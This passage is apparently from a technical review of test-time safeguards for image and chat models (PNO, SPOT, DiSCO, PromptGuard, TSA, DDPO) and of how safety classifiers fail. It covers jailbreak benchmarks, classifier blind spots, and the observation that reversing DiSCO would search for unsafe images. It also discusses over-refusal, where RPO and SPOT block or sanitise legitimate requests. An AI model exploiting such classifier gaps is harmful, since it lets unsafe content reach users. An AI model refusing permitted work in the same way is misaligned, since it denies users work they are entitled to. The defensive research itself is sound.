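PNO depends entirely on $f$, but the photographs used to train Q16 included no explicit nudity. Peng and colleagues tested Q16 on a separate set of images with and without explicit content. It flagged 26% of the explicit images (a recall of 0.26), and its overall accuracy of 45% was worse than guessing. PNO with Q16 would therefore accept about three in four such explicit images unchanged.

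It performed better on the kind of photographs it was designed for, but still missed over a third of the bad ones (a recall of 0.64). It rarely flagged a good one (a precision of 0.97). Its accuracy was 86%, below the 96% that Schramowski and colleagues had reported, perhaps because they left out photographs with borderline ratings.

*UnsafeBench* (2024) tests classifiers more broadly, on about 10,000 hand-labelled images from the web and from Lexica, the gallery that also supplied the I2P prompts. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Across the nine categories that Q16 covers, its F1 score ranged from 0.475 for harassment to 0.784 for shocking images. Q16 was not scored on sexual content, which it does not cover.

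On the AI-generated images alone, Q16 scored 0.836 for shocking content, 0.612 for violence and 0.336 for hate. It missed 31% of all hateful images, and some Nazi and antisemitic symbols got past both Q16 and GPT-4V, a much larger model. When the researchers redrew unsafe images as oil paintings, Q16 and two other classifiers trained on real photographs generally made more mistakes as the style became stronger. I2P prompts often ask for digital or oil paintings, so this weakness applies to PNO's main test.

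Human labels are not a perfect standard either. The annotators in *UnsafeBench* reached only moderate agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.47. Some disagreement between Q16 and the labels therefore reflects different judgments about what counts as unsafe, but such differences can hardly explain a recall of 0.26 on explicit nudity.

Optimisation can make these weaknesses worse, because it may lead to images that Q16 wrongly accepts. *UnsafeBench* found that tiny changes to an image, designed to mislead classifiers, often fooled Q16 and the other conventional ones. PNO does not change pixels directly, and the noise penalty restrains it, so it won't necessarily produce such images. The vision-language models' results suggest that it mostly doesn't, since the share of Stable Diffusion 1.5 images they flagged fell from 31% to 5%.

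### Changing the classifier

An operator can replace the classifier without retraining the image model, because the two are separate. Peng and colleagues tried several replacements. The first was a small network trained on CLIP's image features, using both the photograph collection behind Q16 and a dataset of explicit images. It had a recall of 0.95 on explicit content. Optimising for this classifier, PNO cut the share of unsafe images in the sexual category from 69% to 2%, and no other category ended above 2%. The average CLIP score across the categories fell only slightly, from 28.1 to 26.3.

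The same classifier steered the search and scored the results, so the 2% figure is no more independent than Q16's 1%. The CLIP scores suggest that a classifier that identifies unsafe content more accurately might require smaller changes to the image. However, the plain model had only one attempt per prompt in this test, and there were no outside judges.

Peng and colleagues also combined Q16 with MHSC, an existing classifier that detects sexual content among other things, by averaging the two losses. The share of images flagged in the sexual category fell from 52% to zero, but the CLIP score, which measures fidelity, fell by 6.4 points in that category and by 7.8 for illegal activity.

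Averaging is a questionable way to combine safety checks, because a low loss from one classifier can offset a high loss from the other. Suppose Q16 rates a nude image 90% likely to be safe and MHSC rates it only 20% likely. The losses are 0.5 and 4. Their average, 2.25, is below the threshold, so the image passes. Using the larger loss instead would keep the search going.

The last test swapped the roles and made MHSC the target. The share of images flagged by Q16 fell from 43% to 10%, and the share flagged by vision-language models fell from 31% to 7%. This is evidence that PNO does more than exploit one classifier's quirks. The 10% is also a better estimate than the 1% in the main results of how PNO performs on a classifier it has not optimised for. However, the CLIP score fell to 22.33, and Safe Latent Diffusion did slightly better on both measures, with 9% flagged by Q16 and a CLIP score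 of 23.46. Peng and colleagues report that PNO also did well in the reverse test, with Q16 as the target and MHSC as the judge.

Q16, MHSC and the custom classifier all use CLIP's image features, so they may miss the same unsafe images. The vision-language models are more independent, but one of the four was a version of LLaVA, which also uses CLIP to process images.

Other researchers have handled these problems more carefully. The original I2P protocol in *Safe Latent Diffusion* paired Q16 with NudeNet, a nudity detector, and counted an image as unsafe if either flagged it. *SHIFT* (2026) follows the same rule. The pair had an F1 score of just 0.665 in *UnsafeBench*, but NudeNet covers Q16's largest gap. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) leaves Q16 out of its nudity tests and notes that a low flag rate does not show that the scene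 still fits the prompt. PNO's main results rely on Q16 alone for all seven categories, including sexual content.

It has also become more common to evaluate images with a different classifier from the one used in training or optimisation. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model with NudeNet and an OpenAI moderation service, and keeps Q16 for the final evaluation. The ranking of the methods stayed the same. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) takes its main results from a classifier not used in training, and calls a test with the training classifier a "same-classifier diagnostic". By that standard, PNO's 1% is a diagnostic showing that the optimiser works. The 5% from the vision-language models is a better estimate of how often the images are unsafe.

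### Is the safety guaranteed?

PNO does not literally guarantee safe images, although Peng and colleagues conclude that it offers "a guaranteed level of safety in the generated images". The loop ends after 25 iterations whether or not the image has passed, and in their tests Q16 still flagged 2% of the results in the sexual and violence categories, 12% overall at the smallest step size, and 15% with SDXL.

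An operator could guarantee that every returned image passes Q16 by withholding any that fail. A filter placed after an ordinary image model gives the same guarantee without optimisation, but PNO would refuse fewer requests. On the 331 hard prompts, a filter that allowed the ordinary model ten attempts would still refuse 43% of requests, while PNO would refuse about 1%. Neither would stop the explicit images that Q16 fails to recognise.

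## Prompt projection: replacing a risky prompt with a nearby safe one

PNO can end with an embedding that matches no sentence, so nobody can read what the adjusted prompt means. *SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, first posted February 2026) searches over wordings instead. It replaces a risky prompt with a similar one that the frozen model can illustrate safely, and leaves other prompts unchanged. The paper calls this prompt projection, after the geometric operation that moves a point to the nearest point in a given set. Because the method changes only text, it needs no gradients and works with any image model that accepts a prompt.

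Two years earlier, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024; not the group behind HPSv2) trained a small language model, POSI, to rewrite prompts in *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*. They first trained it to imitate rewrites by GPT-3.5 Turbo, then used reinforcement learning with a reward based on Q16 and the CLIP score. On 300 I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, POSI cut the inappropriate percentage, here the share of images that Q16 or NudeNet flags, from 49% to 24%. To keep training stable, Wu and colleagues computed the CLIP score between the image and the rewritten prompt, so the reward did not directly measure whether the image still matched the user's original prompt. SPOT uses existing language models without further training, and its objective includes closeness to the original prompt.

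### Why change only the risky prompts

A prompt $y$ gives different images with different noise, so the frozen model has a whole distribution of images for it, $P_y$. Let $Q_y$ be the distribution once a safeguard is in place. Lee and colleagues compare the two by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any set $A$ of images:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_y,Q_y)=\sup_A\,|P_y(A)-Q_y(A)|$$

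The distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no images in common. Now let $U$ be an unsafety score between 0 and 1, and write $u(P_y)$ for its average over $P_y$. That average equals the integral, over all thresholds $t$ from 0 to 1, of the probability that the score reaches $t$. The images that reach $t$ form one of the sets $A$, so

$$u(P_y)-u(Q_y)=\int_0^1\big[P_y(U\ge t)-Q_y(U\ge t)\big]\,dt$$

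$$\le\int_0^1\mathrm{TV}(P_y,Q_y)\,dt=\mathrm{TV}(P_y,Q_y)$$

A prompt's unsafety therefore cannot fall by more than the distance between its old and new image distributions. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.1 requires a distance of at least 0.5. But if only 2% of prompts are this risky and the safeguard leaves the rest alone, the average distance over all prompts can be as small as 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. A safeguard that moved every prompt's distribution by 0.5 would have an average distance fifty times as large and would not necessarily be safer.

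The bound supports selective intervention, but it gives no reason to rewrite prompts. Suppose a prompt gives an unsafe image 60% of the time, and the program redraws until a perfect classifier accepts the image. Unsafety falls from 0.6 to 0, and the distance is exactly 0.6, the smallest the bound allows. Rewriting the prompt usually produces a much larger distance. "A red car" and "a blue car" lead to almost entirely different images, so their distance is close to 1, although most people would call the two requests similar. The practical reason to rewrite is that some prompts almost always give unsafe images, as PNO's tests showed, so redrawing rarely helps.

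### The ideal projection

The operator first chooses a tolerance $\tau$. The safe set contains every prompt whose images have an average unsafety of at most $\tau$ under the frozen model. An ideal projection would keep these prompts and replace any other prompt with the nearest member of the set. Distance here is the angle between two sentence embeddings:

$$d(y,y')=\arccos\frac{\phi(y)\cdot\phi(y')}{\|\phi(y)\|\,\|\phi(y')\|}$$

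Lee and colleagues prove that after an ideal projection, the average unsafety is at most $\tau$. This follows from the definition, because every prompt that reaches the model is then in the safe set.

It is hard to determine which prompts are safe. Even with a perfect judge that labels each image safe or unsafe, one would need 59 safe images in a row to be 95% confident that a prompt produces unsafe images at most 5% of the time. Testing dozens of candidate rewrites this way would take thousands of images per request.

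### What SPOT does instead

SPOT approximates the projection in two stages, using a language model for the search and a vision-language model for the final check. With the default settings, a run goes as follows.

1. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which receives only text at this stage, proposes 16 rewrites of the prompt.
2. The same model estimates how unsafe each rewrite is. The program combines this estimate with the distance from the original prompt and keeps the best candidate. The current prompt also competes.
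3. The search continues from the winner for up to three rounds, or until the estimate is at most $\tau=0.05$.
4. The frozen image model makes one image from the chosen prompt, and a second model, SafeQwen2.5-VL-7B, rates it. If the rating is at most 0.05, the user gets the image. Otherwise the program starts again from the original prompt with new rewrites, until it runs out of retries.

Both models rate unsafety by choosing between the answers A, for safe, and B, for unsafe. The program reads off the probabilities of the two answers and computes $\hat u=p_B/(p_A+p_B)$. To pass at 0.05, "safe" must be at least 19 times as probable as "unsafe". The search then minimises

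$$J(y,y')=d(y,y')+\alpha\max\{\hat u(y')-\tau,\,0\}$$

with $\alpha=20$. Take one rewrite at a distance of 0.3 with an estimated unsafety of 0.10, and another at a distance of 1.0 with an estimate of 0.04. The first scores 0.3 + 20 × 0.05 = 1.3 and the second scores 1.0, so the second wins despite being much further from the original. If the original prompt already meets the tolerance, its score is 0 and no different wording can beat it, which is how SPOT leaves harmless prompts unchanged.

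The same rule creates a weakness that the paper does not discuss. When the language model rates a prompt as harmless but the resulting image fails the check, the published algorithm chooses the same wording again, because every retry starts from the original prompt, whose score is still 0. For such prompts, SPOT only redraws the noise until an image passes.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorem applies to the ideal safe set, but the procedure relies on two fallible judges. The first is a language model that rates a prompt's safety from its text, and the second checks the generated image. To test the first, Lee and colleagues sent 1,000 risky prompts unchanged to Stable Diffusion 1.5, and only 4.4% of the images passed the second judge. Of the 10 prompts that the language model rated safest, 9 produced an image that passed, but of the 100 it rated safest, only 36 did. The text rating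 therefore helps to order candidates but could not replace the image check.

The second judge checks a single image, so its approval is weak evidence of what the same prompt would produce with other noise. Judging by its name, it is a safety-tuned version of the rewriting model, so the two may well fail on the same cases. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that acceptance covers only one sample, and that results depend on the judge, its definition of unsafe content and the number of retries. They recommend SPOT as one layer among several safeguards.

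On average, SPOT needed 1.78 attempts per prompt. For 3.6% of prompts, no attempt passed the check, and the program returned the last image anyway. An operator could withhold those images instead.

The definition of "safe" is also very strict. The rewriter's instructions call for a "bright, cheerful, colorful, and relaxed scene suitable even for very young children", and prioritise this mood over the original atmosphere. The image judge must reject any image it is not completely sure is safe for toddlers. This explains the 4.4% pass rate. Q16 and NudeNet flagged only about half of the images from similar prompts, so the judge probably rejected around nine in ten of the images that neither detector flagged.

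### Results on four datasets

Lee and colleagues tested SPOT on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. They used risky prompts from three datasets (the 8,000 test prompts of CoProV2, the I2P prompts and 932 prompts from Unsafe Diffusion) and 3,000 harmless COCO captions. They chose all settings using CoProV2.

The rivals included two other methods that rewrite the prompt after checking generated images: VALOR, which needs no training, and IPR, which does. Another, Latent Guard, refuses prompts whose embeddings look risky. The results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 included:

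| Method | CoProV2, flagged | I2P, flagged | Unsafe Diffusion, flagged | COCO, FID | COCO, CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 51% | 36% | 52% | 32.3 | 33.4 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 27% | 19% | 30% | 36.3 | 32.2 |
| PNO | 13% | 19% | 29% | 48.9 | 30.4 |
| POSI | 16% | 15% | 19% | 34.3 | 28.5 |
| VALOR | 16% | 18% | 18% | 32.6 | 33.3 |
| Latent Guard | 6% | 16% | 10% | 33.6 | 33.3 |
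| IPR | 8% | 8% | 9% | 37.8 | 30.1 |
| SPOT | 4% | 6% | 4% | 32.5 | 33.4 |

SPOT had the lowest share of flagged images on every set of risky prompts, and the same was true for the two other image models. Its search used neither Q16 nor NudeNet, so these figures are better evidence than PNO's 1%, which was measured with the classifier PNO optimised for. They still don't count unsafe images that the detectors miss.

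The February version reported a reduction of 16.7% to 60.0% relative to strong rivals. The May version, which adds IPR to the comparison, reports 14.2% to 44.4%. The new upper figure does not fit the results above, where SPOT's 4% on Unsafe Diffusion is 56% lower than IPR's 9%. SPOT's lead over the best rival was between one and five percentage points. The paper reports no error bars, and replacing the sentence-embedding model changed SPOT's rates by one or two points, so the smallest leads are uncertain. However, SPOT consistently ranked first across three models, which is unlikely to be luck.

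The PNO figures look worse than they should. They show FID rising from 32 to 49 on COCO, whereas PNO barely changed such images in Peng and colleagues' own test, so the two groups probably ran it with different settings.

On COCO, SPOT left 97.7% of the prompts unchanged, compared with 92.4% for VALOR, 54.9% for IPR and 25.9% for POSI. FID and the CLIP score stayed almost the same on all three image models. This selectivity is desirable under the trade-off bound, but COCO is an easy test because its captions describe everyday scenes and the judge's instructions list COCO-style pictures as an example of safe content. A request for a horror film poster or a battlefield painting may be legitimate, but SPOT instructs its rewriter to make it cheerful.

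Lee and colleagues also compared many methods and found that those that produced fewer unsafe images tended to change the pictures from COCO captions more. They take this as support for the bound, but the bound requires change only for risky prompts. SPOT also had the lowest share of flagged images and barely changed the COCO pictures.

### How far the rewrites drift

All the fidelity scores come from COCO, so they do not show how well SPOT preserves a risky request. The examples are not encouraging. In one test, an attack garbled the prompt "A xenophobic graffiti defaces the wall of a multicultural neighborhood", and SPOT turned the result into a request for "a vibrant mural celebrating diversity and unity". The picture is safe and still has a painted wall, but its message is the opposite, so it would be no use for illustrating an article about hate crime.

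The distance term in the objective may not prevent such reversals. Sentence embeddings often place two texts on the same subject close together even when they contradict each other, and with $\alpha=20$, distance matters little until a candidate is nearly safe. Lee and colleagues concede that when the unsafe content is the point of the request, there may be no rewrite that both preserves the meaning and meets the tolerance.

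The search is also only approximately a projection. A true projection would leave its own output unchanged, since that output is already in the safe set. When SPOT was given its own rewrites as input, it changed 22% of them.

Prompt projection works better with larger language models. The share of CoProV2 images flagged fell from 12% with the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 2% as model size increased, with most of the improvement reached by 7 billion parameters.

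### Time per prompt

The reported time per prompt, including rewriting and checking, is 0.38 seconds for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.40 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.58 for SDXL. Using the image judge throughout the search took four to five times as long. SPOT was 22% faster than VALOR and 61% faster than IPR.

These are probably throughput figures for a machine with eight H100 cards, so a single user would wait longer. In the DTO tests, Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 1.3 seconds to make one ordinary image on an H100, and SPOT makes 1.78 images on average and also runs the language model. If all eight cards worked in parallel, 0.38 seconds per prompt is about 3 seconds of work on one card, which is still far less than PNO needs when it has to differentiate the sampler repeatedly.

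### DiSCO: finding words to append

*DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, August 2026) ranks candidate prompts by the images they produce, whereas SPOT ranks them by their text alone. DiSCO treats the image model and any existing safeguards as a black box that takes prompts and returns images. It intervenes only if a safety check flags the first image, in which case it searches for 12 tokens (words or parts of words) to append to the prompt. The group behind DiSCO is different from the one behind DTO.

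The search needs a few examples. For each system, at least three people label images that the system made from I2P prompts, and DiSCO keeps 25 safe and 25 unsafe ones. At each step, it picks eight of each at random and compares every new image $x$ with them, using CLIP's image encoder:

$$J(x)=(1-\lambda)\,\overline{\cos}(x,\text{safe})-\lambda\,\overline{\cos}(x,\text{unsafe})$$

The bars denote averages over the eight images, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. An image with an average similarity of 0.5 to the safe examples and 0.6 to the unsafe ones scores −0.05. If a suffix swaps the two similarities, the score rises to 0.05.

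The language model Llama 3 8B proposes four next tokens, and the image model generates a trial image for each, using only 4 denoising steps. For each later token, the program keeps the four best prompts and tries four continuations of each. Twelve tokens therefore take 4 + 11 × 16 = 180 trial images. The system then uses the winning prompt to generate a final image at full quality.

Zhang and colleagues tested DiSCO on four undefended image models and on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four different safeguards, using four collections of adversarial prompts designed to elicit nudity. The attack success rate, which is the share of prompts that produced an image NudeNet flagged, fell from 32.9% to 18.8% on average and fell in all 32 combinations of system and attack. The relative reduction averaged 37.3% for the undefended models and 52.5% for the defended ones, so DiSCO seems most useful on top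 of another safeguard.

Much of this gain comes from generating another image when the first is unsafe, which doesn't happen without DiSCO. In an ablation on 340 prompts whose first image from Stable Diffusion 1.4 was unsafe, a suffix chosen without search left 73.2% unsafe, and the full search left 63.1%. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement therefore came without the search's 180 trial images. The ablation did not test redrawing from the original prompt, which would have shown how much the added words contribute.

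The ablation also shows that the safe examples add almost nothing. Scoring only by similarity to the safe images left 73.0% unsafe, no better than skipping the search, while scoring only by distance from the unsafe images left 63.8%. The method is also easy to misuse because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, reversing the weights would turn it into a search for unsafe images.

The search takes 72 to 140 seconds per flagged prompt, depending on the image model and the graphics card. If 2% of requests needed a 72-second search, the average request would take only 1.4 seconds longer, but users with flagged prompts would wait over a minute. The image may still be unsafe after the search, so an operator would want to repeat the safety check before returning it.

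Appending words keeps the original prompt intact, but the subject of the image can still change. Occasionally the suffix introduces something common in the training data, such as the Minions from the animated films, which then dominates the image. Zhang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.84 to 0.92 between the text embeddings of prompts with and without the suffix, but this is a weak test of fidelity because the longer prompt contains the shorter one. When they applied DiSCO to 100 harmless COCO captions, the CLIP score for Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 26.5 to 25.1. The drop should be smaller in normal use, since few harmless captions would trigger the search.

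### PromptGuard: one addition for every prompt

*PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also adds something to the end of the prompt, but it learns the addition in advance and uses the same one for every request. The addition consists of vectors for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content. An optimiser sets the numbers in these vectors directly, so they don't correspond to words. PromptGuard inserts them just before the text encoder processes the prompt. This requires access to the encoder, so PromptGuard, unlike DiSCO, can't work with a closed commercial model.

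To train the vectors, Yuan and colleagues collected 789 harmful prompts and generated an image for each. They then made a safer version of every image with SDEdit, which adds noise to a picture and denoises it under a different prompt. For a harmful prompt, training minimises

$$\mathcal L=-\lambda\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{\text{unsafe}},c)-\epsilon\|^2+(1-\lambda)\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{\text{safe}},c)-\epsilon'\|^2$$

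where $c$ is the prompt embedding with the learned vector included, and $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ are the noise in each image. The first term makes the frozen network worse at reconstructing the unsafe image, and the second makes it better at reconstructing the safe one. (The paper prints plain differences, but it presumably means squared errors, because a plain difference could fall without limit.) Another 200 harmless prompts, with an ordinary denoising loss, are there to protect normal images. Training each category separately prevents conflicts between them, and an operator can add a new category without retraining the others.

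PromptGuard needs no search at generation time, and Yuan and colleagues report that it ran 3.8 times faster than earlier moderation methods. On average, one classifier labelled 5.84% of its images from harmful prompts as unsafe, and a vision-language model labelled 6.18% as unsafe. When Lee and colleagues tested PromptGuard on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7% of images were flagged on CoProV2, 12% on I2P and 11% on Unsafe Diffusion. The rates on I2P and Unsafe Diffusion were between two and three times SPOT's.

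The larger difference concerns harmless prompts. Yuan and colleagues say that PromptGuard preserves the quality of images from these prompts, but Lee and colleagues found that on COCO captions it worsened FID from 32.3 to 46.4 and the CLIP score from 33.4 to 27.7. Lee and colleagues were testing a competitor, and their PNO results suggest that their reruns may understate how well rival methods perform. Still, some damage is likely because PromptGuard adds the same vectors to every prompt, including the great majority that need no correction. PromptGuard also doesn't check the finished image, so it can't detect when the vectors have failed. DiSCO could in principle handle those failures, but Zhang and colleagues combined it with four other safeguards, not with PromptGuard.

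## Test-Time Safety Alignment: changing a chat model's input embeddings

A chat model also receives its prompt as a list of vectors, so a program can steer the model by changing those vectors. Test-Time Safety Alignment (TSA), a method from April 2026, does this to make replies safer. When a moderation service rates a reply as harmful, the program slightly changes the prompt's vectors and generates a new reply, repeating this for up to ten rounds. TSA needs no training beforehand and doesn't change the model's weights. Like PNO, it checks the finished output and leaves it unchanged if it passes, but TSA has to work without gradients.

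### Why text is harder to optimise than images

A language model splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector for each one in a table. These vectors, called word embeddings, form a matrix $X$ with one row per token. The model uses $X$ to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

The chain rule can't be applied through the picking step. A small change to $X$ shifts the probabilities slightly, but the reply stays the same until the model picks a different token. Everything after that token may then change too, because each token depends on the ones before it. The score of the reply is therefore flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. *Test-Time Anchoring for Discrete Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) likewise notes that an image decoder can pass a gradient back to the generator, while a reward model that takes sampled tokens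 as input cannot.

One remedy is to avoid picking. In *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026), the next input is a weighted average of all the token embeddings $w_v$:

$$\hat e=\sum_v\alpha_v w_v,\qquad \alpha=\mathrm{softmax}(\ell/\tau)$$

$\ell$ is the vector of the model's raw token scores, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights are spread across tokens. If two tokens get weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the next input is 70% of the first token's vector plus 30% of the second's. Gradients can pass through this mixture, but a commercial moderation service accepts only text, so it cannot score the mixture. *Seek in the Dark* (2025) instead optimises a model's internal vectors by reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each sampled text.

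Partly generated text also gives no preview of the full response, whereas Null-TTA and DATE can score a rough estimate of the whole image before it is finished. The reward models that *∇-Reasoner* (2026) works with usually give one score for the entire response. Chat models also tend either to refuse or to comply, with few intermediate responses to help an optimiser move gradually from one to the other.

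### The earlier method for toxic text

TSA builds on TIDE, which Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) tested on an easier problem in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*. Their models had learned only to continue text and had no safety training. Each model added 20 tokens to a short prompt, and Google's Perspective API rated the continuation from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). TIDE adjusted the input embeddings until the rating fell below 0.5.

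Toxic continuations were rare on 23,679 ordinary prompts even without the method. A harder test used 1,199 provocative prompts and sampled three continuations for each. The share of these prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 64% to 0.3% for GPT-2 Large and from 62% to 6% for Llama 3.1-8B. Llama's text became less fluent, with its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to a larger model, rising from 3.5 to 5.2. With RAD, a method that makes toxic tokens less likely during generation, 10% of the prompts still had a toxic continuation at about the same perplexity.

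Saglam and Kalogerias also rated the continuations with a held-out scorer, Detoxify. TIDE's average maximum score for Llama was 0.123, only slightly below RAD's 0.127. The unoptimised model scored 0.57 on Perspective, and they report similar Detoxify scores for the base models. Most of the reduction in toxicity therefore seems real.

### How TSA finds a direction

TSA uses OpenAI's moderation service, which returns a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories of harm, such as violence, hate and advice on illegal acts. TSA aims to reduce $\Phi(X)=h(f(X))$, where $f(X)$ is the reply and $h$ gives the highest of its 13 scores.

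1. Generate a reply from the current embeddings and score it. If the score is below 0.1, stop.
2. Otherwise, make eight altered copies of the embeddings by adding Gaussian noise $\mu U_i$, then generate and score a reply for each.
3. Estimate the gradient from the changes in score:

$$g=\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

4. Rescale $g$ to length 1 and move the embeddings a distance $\eta$ against it. If the cosine similarity to the original embeddings has dropped below 0.2, pull them back to that limit.

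After ten rounds without success, the program returns the embeddings with the lowest score so far. If the first reply passes, the program uses one generation and one moderation query. A prompt that needs one step takes ten of each: the first reply, eight trials and the new reply. Ten failed rounds take 90 of each. The published algorithm never returns a trial reply, even if one of the eight is harmless.

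DNO's black-box version uses the same formula to estimate the gradient from scores alone. The formula works even where the score jumps, because it averages over noise. Suppose that $X$ is a single number and the score is 1 (unsafe) below zero and 0 (safe) above it. At $X=-0.05$ the exact derivative is zero. But with $\mu=0.1$, 31% of the trials land on the safe side and the formula gives −3.5 on average, so the program moves $X$ up towards safety. Saglam and Kalogerias argue that this kind of update is near-optimal if the score changes smoothly. That assumption is doubtful for a reply that jumps from one token to another, and they partly acknowledge this by saying that it cannot be verified.

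The estimate is also about as rough as DNO's, because it uses eight trials to cover about 582,000 numbers (the adversarial test prompts average 142 tokens, and Llama 3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per token). The noise in each trial is also large. At TSA's settings for Llama, it moves each token's vector by about 6.4, while the step that follows moves it by about 0.11.

Test-Time Safety Alignment reports that even one trial per round could give a usable direction, and that Llama's results hardly depended on the number of trials or the amount of noise. The paper explains this by saying that safe replies are close by in many directions. If so, a random nudge of the same length might work nearly as well, as long as the program checks the reply and tries again. The paper reports neither that control nor a run that only kept the safest of ten replies.

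### Results on five chat models

The tests used two sets of harmful prompts. WildJailbreak supplied 2,000 adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training, and HarmBench supplied 400 direct requests. The developers generated three replies per prompt, each 128 tokens long, at a temperature of 0.1, where a model nearly always picks its most probable token. The moderation service flagged this many prompts:

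| Model | Adversarial, before | Adversarial, with TSA | Direct, before | Direct, with TSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 165 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 218 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5-4B | 126 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemma 3-1B | 278 | 59 | 42 | 14 |

On the adversarial prompts that needed optimisation, the search took one step on average for Llama, about two for Qwen3 and almost six for Gemma. It ran for 12 to 28 seconds per prompt on two graphics cards.

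The developers compared TSA with three other defences, on Llama only. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in ten copies of the prompt and returns a reply that agrees with the majority. RESTA works similarly but adds noise to the embeddings. AdaSteer shifts the model's internal activations along directions computed from harmful and harmless examples. On the adversarial prompts, SmoothLLM left 122 flagged, RESTA 199 and AdaSteer 85. On the direct requests, SmoothLLM reduced the count from 17 to 13, but AdaSteer raised it to 22 and RESTA to 25. TSA had a large advantage in this test because it queries the moderation service used for scoring, and the other three do not.

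The zeros largely follow from the stopping rule. For the four larger models, the highest score after optimisation was between 0.096 and 0.100 in every test, just under the limit of 0.1. If the developers had generated fresh replies from the final embeddings, a few would probably have scored above the limit, so the figures seem to describe replies that the search had already accepted. Like PNO's 1% on Q16, they show that the search nearly always finds a reply that passes. TSA's evaluation has no check like TIDE's with Detoxify.

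A held-out scorer would be useful because the moderation model is far from perfect. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists its accuracy by category as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. The model scores 0.95 on sexual content, but 0.75 on advice on illegal acts, 0.67 on instructions for self-harm and 0.64 on threatening harassment. Replies may also be harder to judge than prompts. On three benchmarks that label both, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) found that safety classifiers of the same size did worse on replies. The gap was widest on a benchmark with adversarial prompts, where the classifier easily flagged the prompts but missed many harmful replies.

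Gemma's failures suggest that TSA depends on the safety training a model already has. TSA's developers say this too, though they also suspect that Gemma's small embeddings, with 1,152 numbers per token, contributed. Embedding size seems the weaker explanation, since TIDE worked well on GPT-2 Large, which has 1,280. GPT-2 had no safety training, but it only had to continue a sentence with less offensive words. A chat model that has started to answer a dangerous question usually has to change its response completely, which is easier if it has learned to refuse.

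### What the user gets instead

TSA does not require the model to refuse. The moderation score depends on the words in the reply, so a harmless answer passes, and a refusal that repeats the harmful request may fail. Some of the replies that the service flagged before optimisation may therefore have been refusals already. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide also warns that such refusals may be flagged, and advises against using the scores to block content automatically.

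The developers argue that the model can still give a substantive answer, but they do not report how often it refused or how useful the new replies were. Their other observations suggest that the new replies tended to be refusals. The developers suggest that the nudge helps the model recognise a disguised request as malicious, so it answers more cautiously. They also tried reversing the search to find more harmful replies. This failed, which they attribute to safety training that makes the model refuse for most nearby embeddings.

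As with PNO, a plain filter that replaced every flagged reply with a stock refusal would also let nothing flagged through, with no search and no 12-second wait. The missing measurement therefore matters a great deal, because TSA is worth using only if its replies are more helpful than the stock refusal.

The harmless test set was 210 WildJailbreak prompts that look like attacks but ask for nothing dangerous. The service flagged at most three per model before optimisation and none afterwards. This is a poor test of usefulness, because wrongly refusing a harmless request also gives a low score. Still, the damage is likely to be small, because most harmless replies pass the first check and reach the user unchanged. TSA can replace some acceptable replies, since the search starts at a score of 0.1, a stricter limit than the service's own flag. For GPT-OSS, the service flagged none, yet the highest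 score fell from 0.270 to 0.097, so TSA must have replaced at least one acceptable reply.

The tests also cut replies off at 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph. The developers consider this long enough because any harmful passage within those tokens raises the score, but a longer reply could become harmful after that point. In real use, the program would have to generate and score the whole reply before showing any of it.

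Nobody can see TSA's changes by reading the prompt, because the altered vectors are still closest to the original tokens and convert back into exactly the user's words. With SPOT, an operator can at least read the new prompt. TSA also needs access to the embedding layer, so only a closed model's provider can use it on that model.

### Defensive prompts prepared in advance

Adding the same safety instruction to every request takes less compute. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that results vary widely by model. With a short handwritten instruction, one Mistral model still complied with 55% of harmful requests, while some heavily safety-trained models began to refuse harmless ones. The paper's method, DRO, therefore learns a set of vectors to use as the instruction. Two other methods, PAT and RPO, learn a fixed string of tokens.

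Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, compared these three with DDPO, their own method, which adapts to each request. They measured how often nine kinds of harmful prompt succeeded and how often the model properly answered 500 harmless requests that merely sound alarming. Two of their five models gave these results:

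| Defence | Vicuna, attacks succeeded | Vicuna, harmless answered | Openchat, attacks succeeded | Openchat, harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 91% | 71% | 96% |
| PAT | 21% | 79% | 69% | 96% |
| RPO | 3% | 12% | 71% | 89% |
| DRO | 16% | 85% | 63% | 98% |
| DDPO | 1% | 96% | 1% | 96% |

RPO protected Vicuna mainly by damaging its general ability. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 55% to 26%. None of the fixed prompts did much to protect Openchat, whose safety training is weak.

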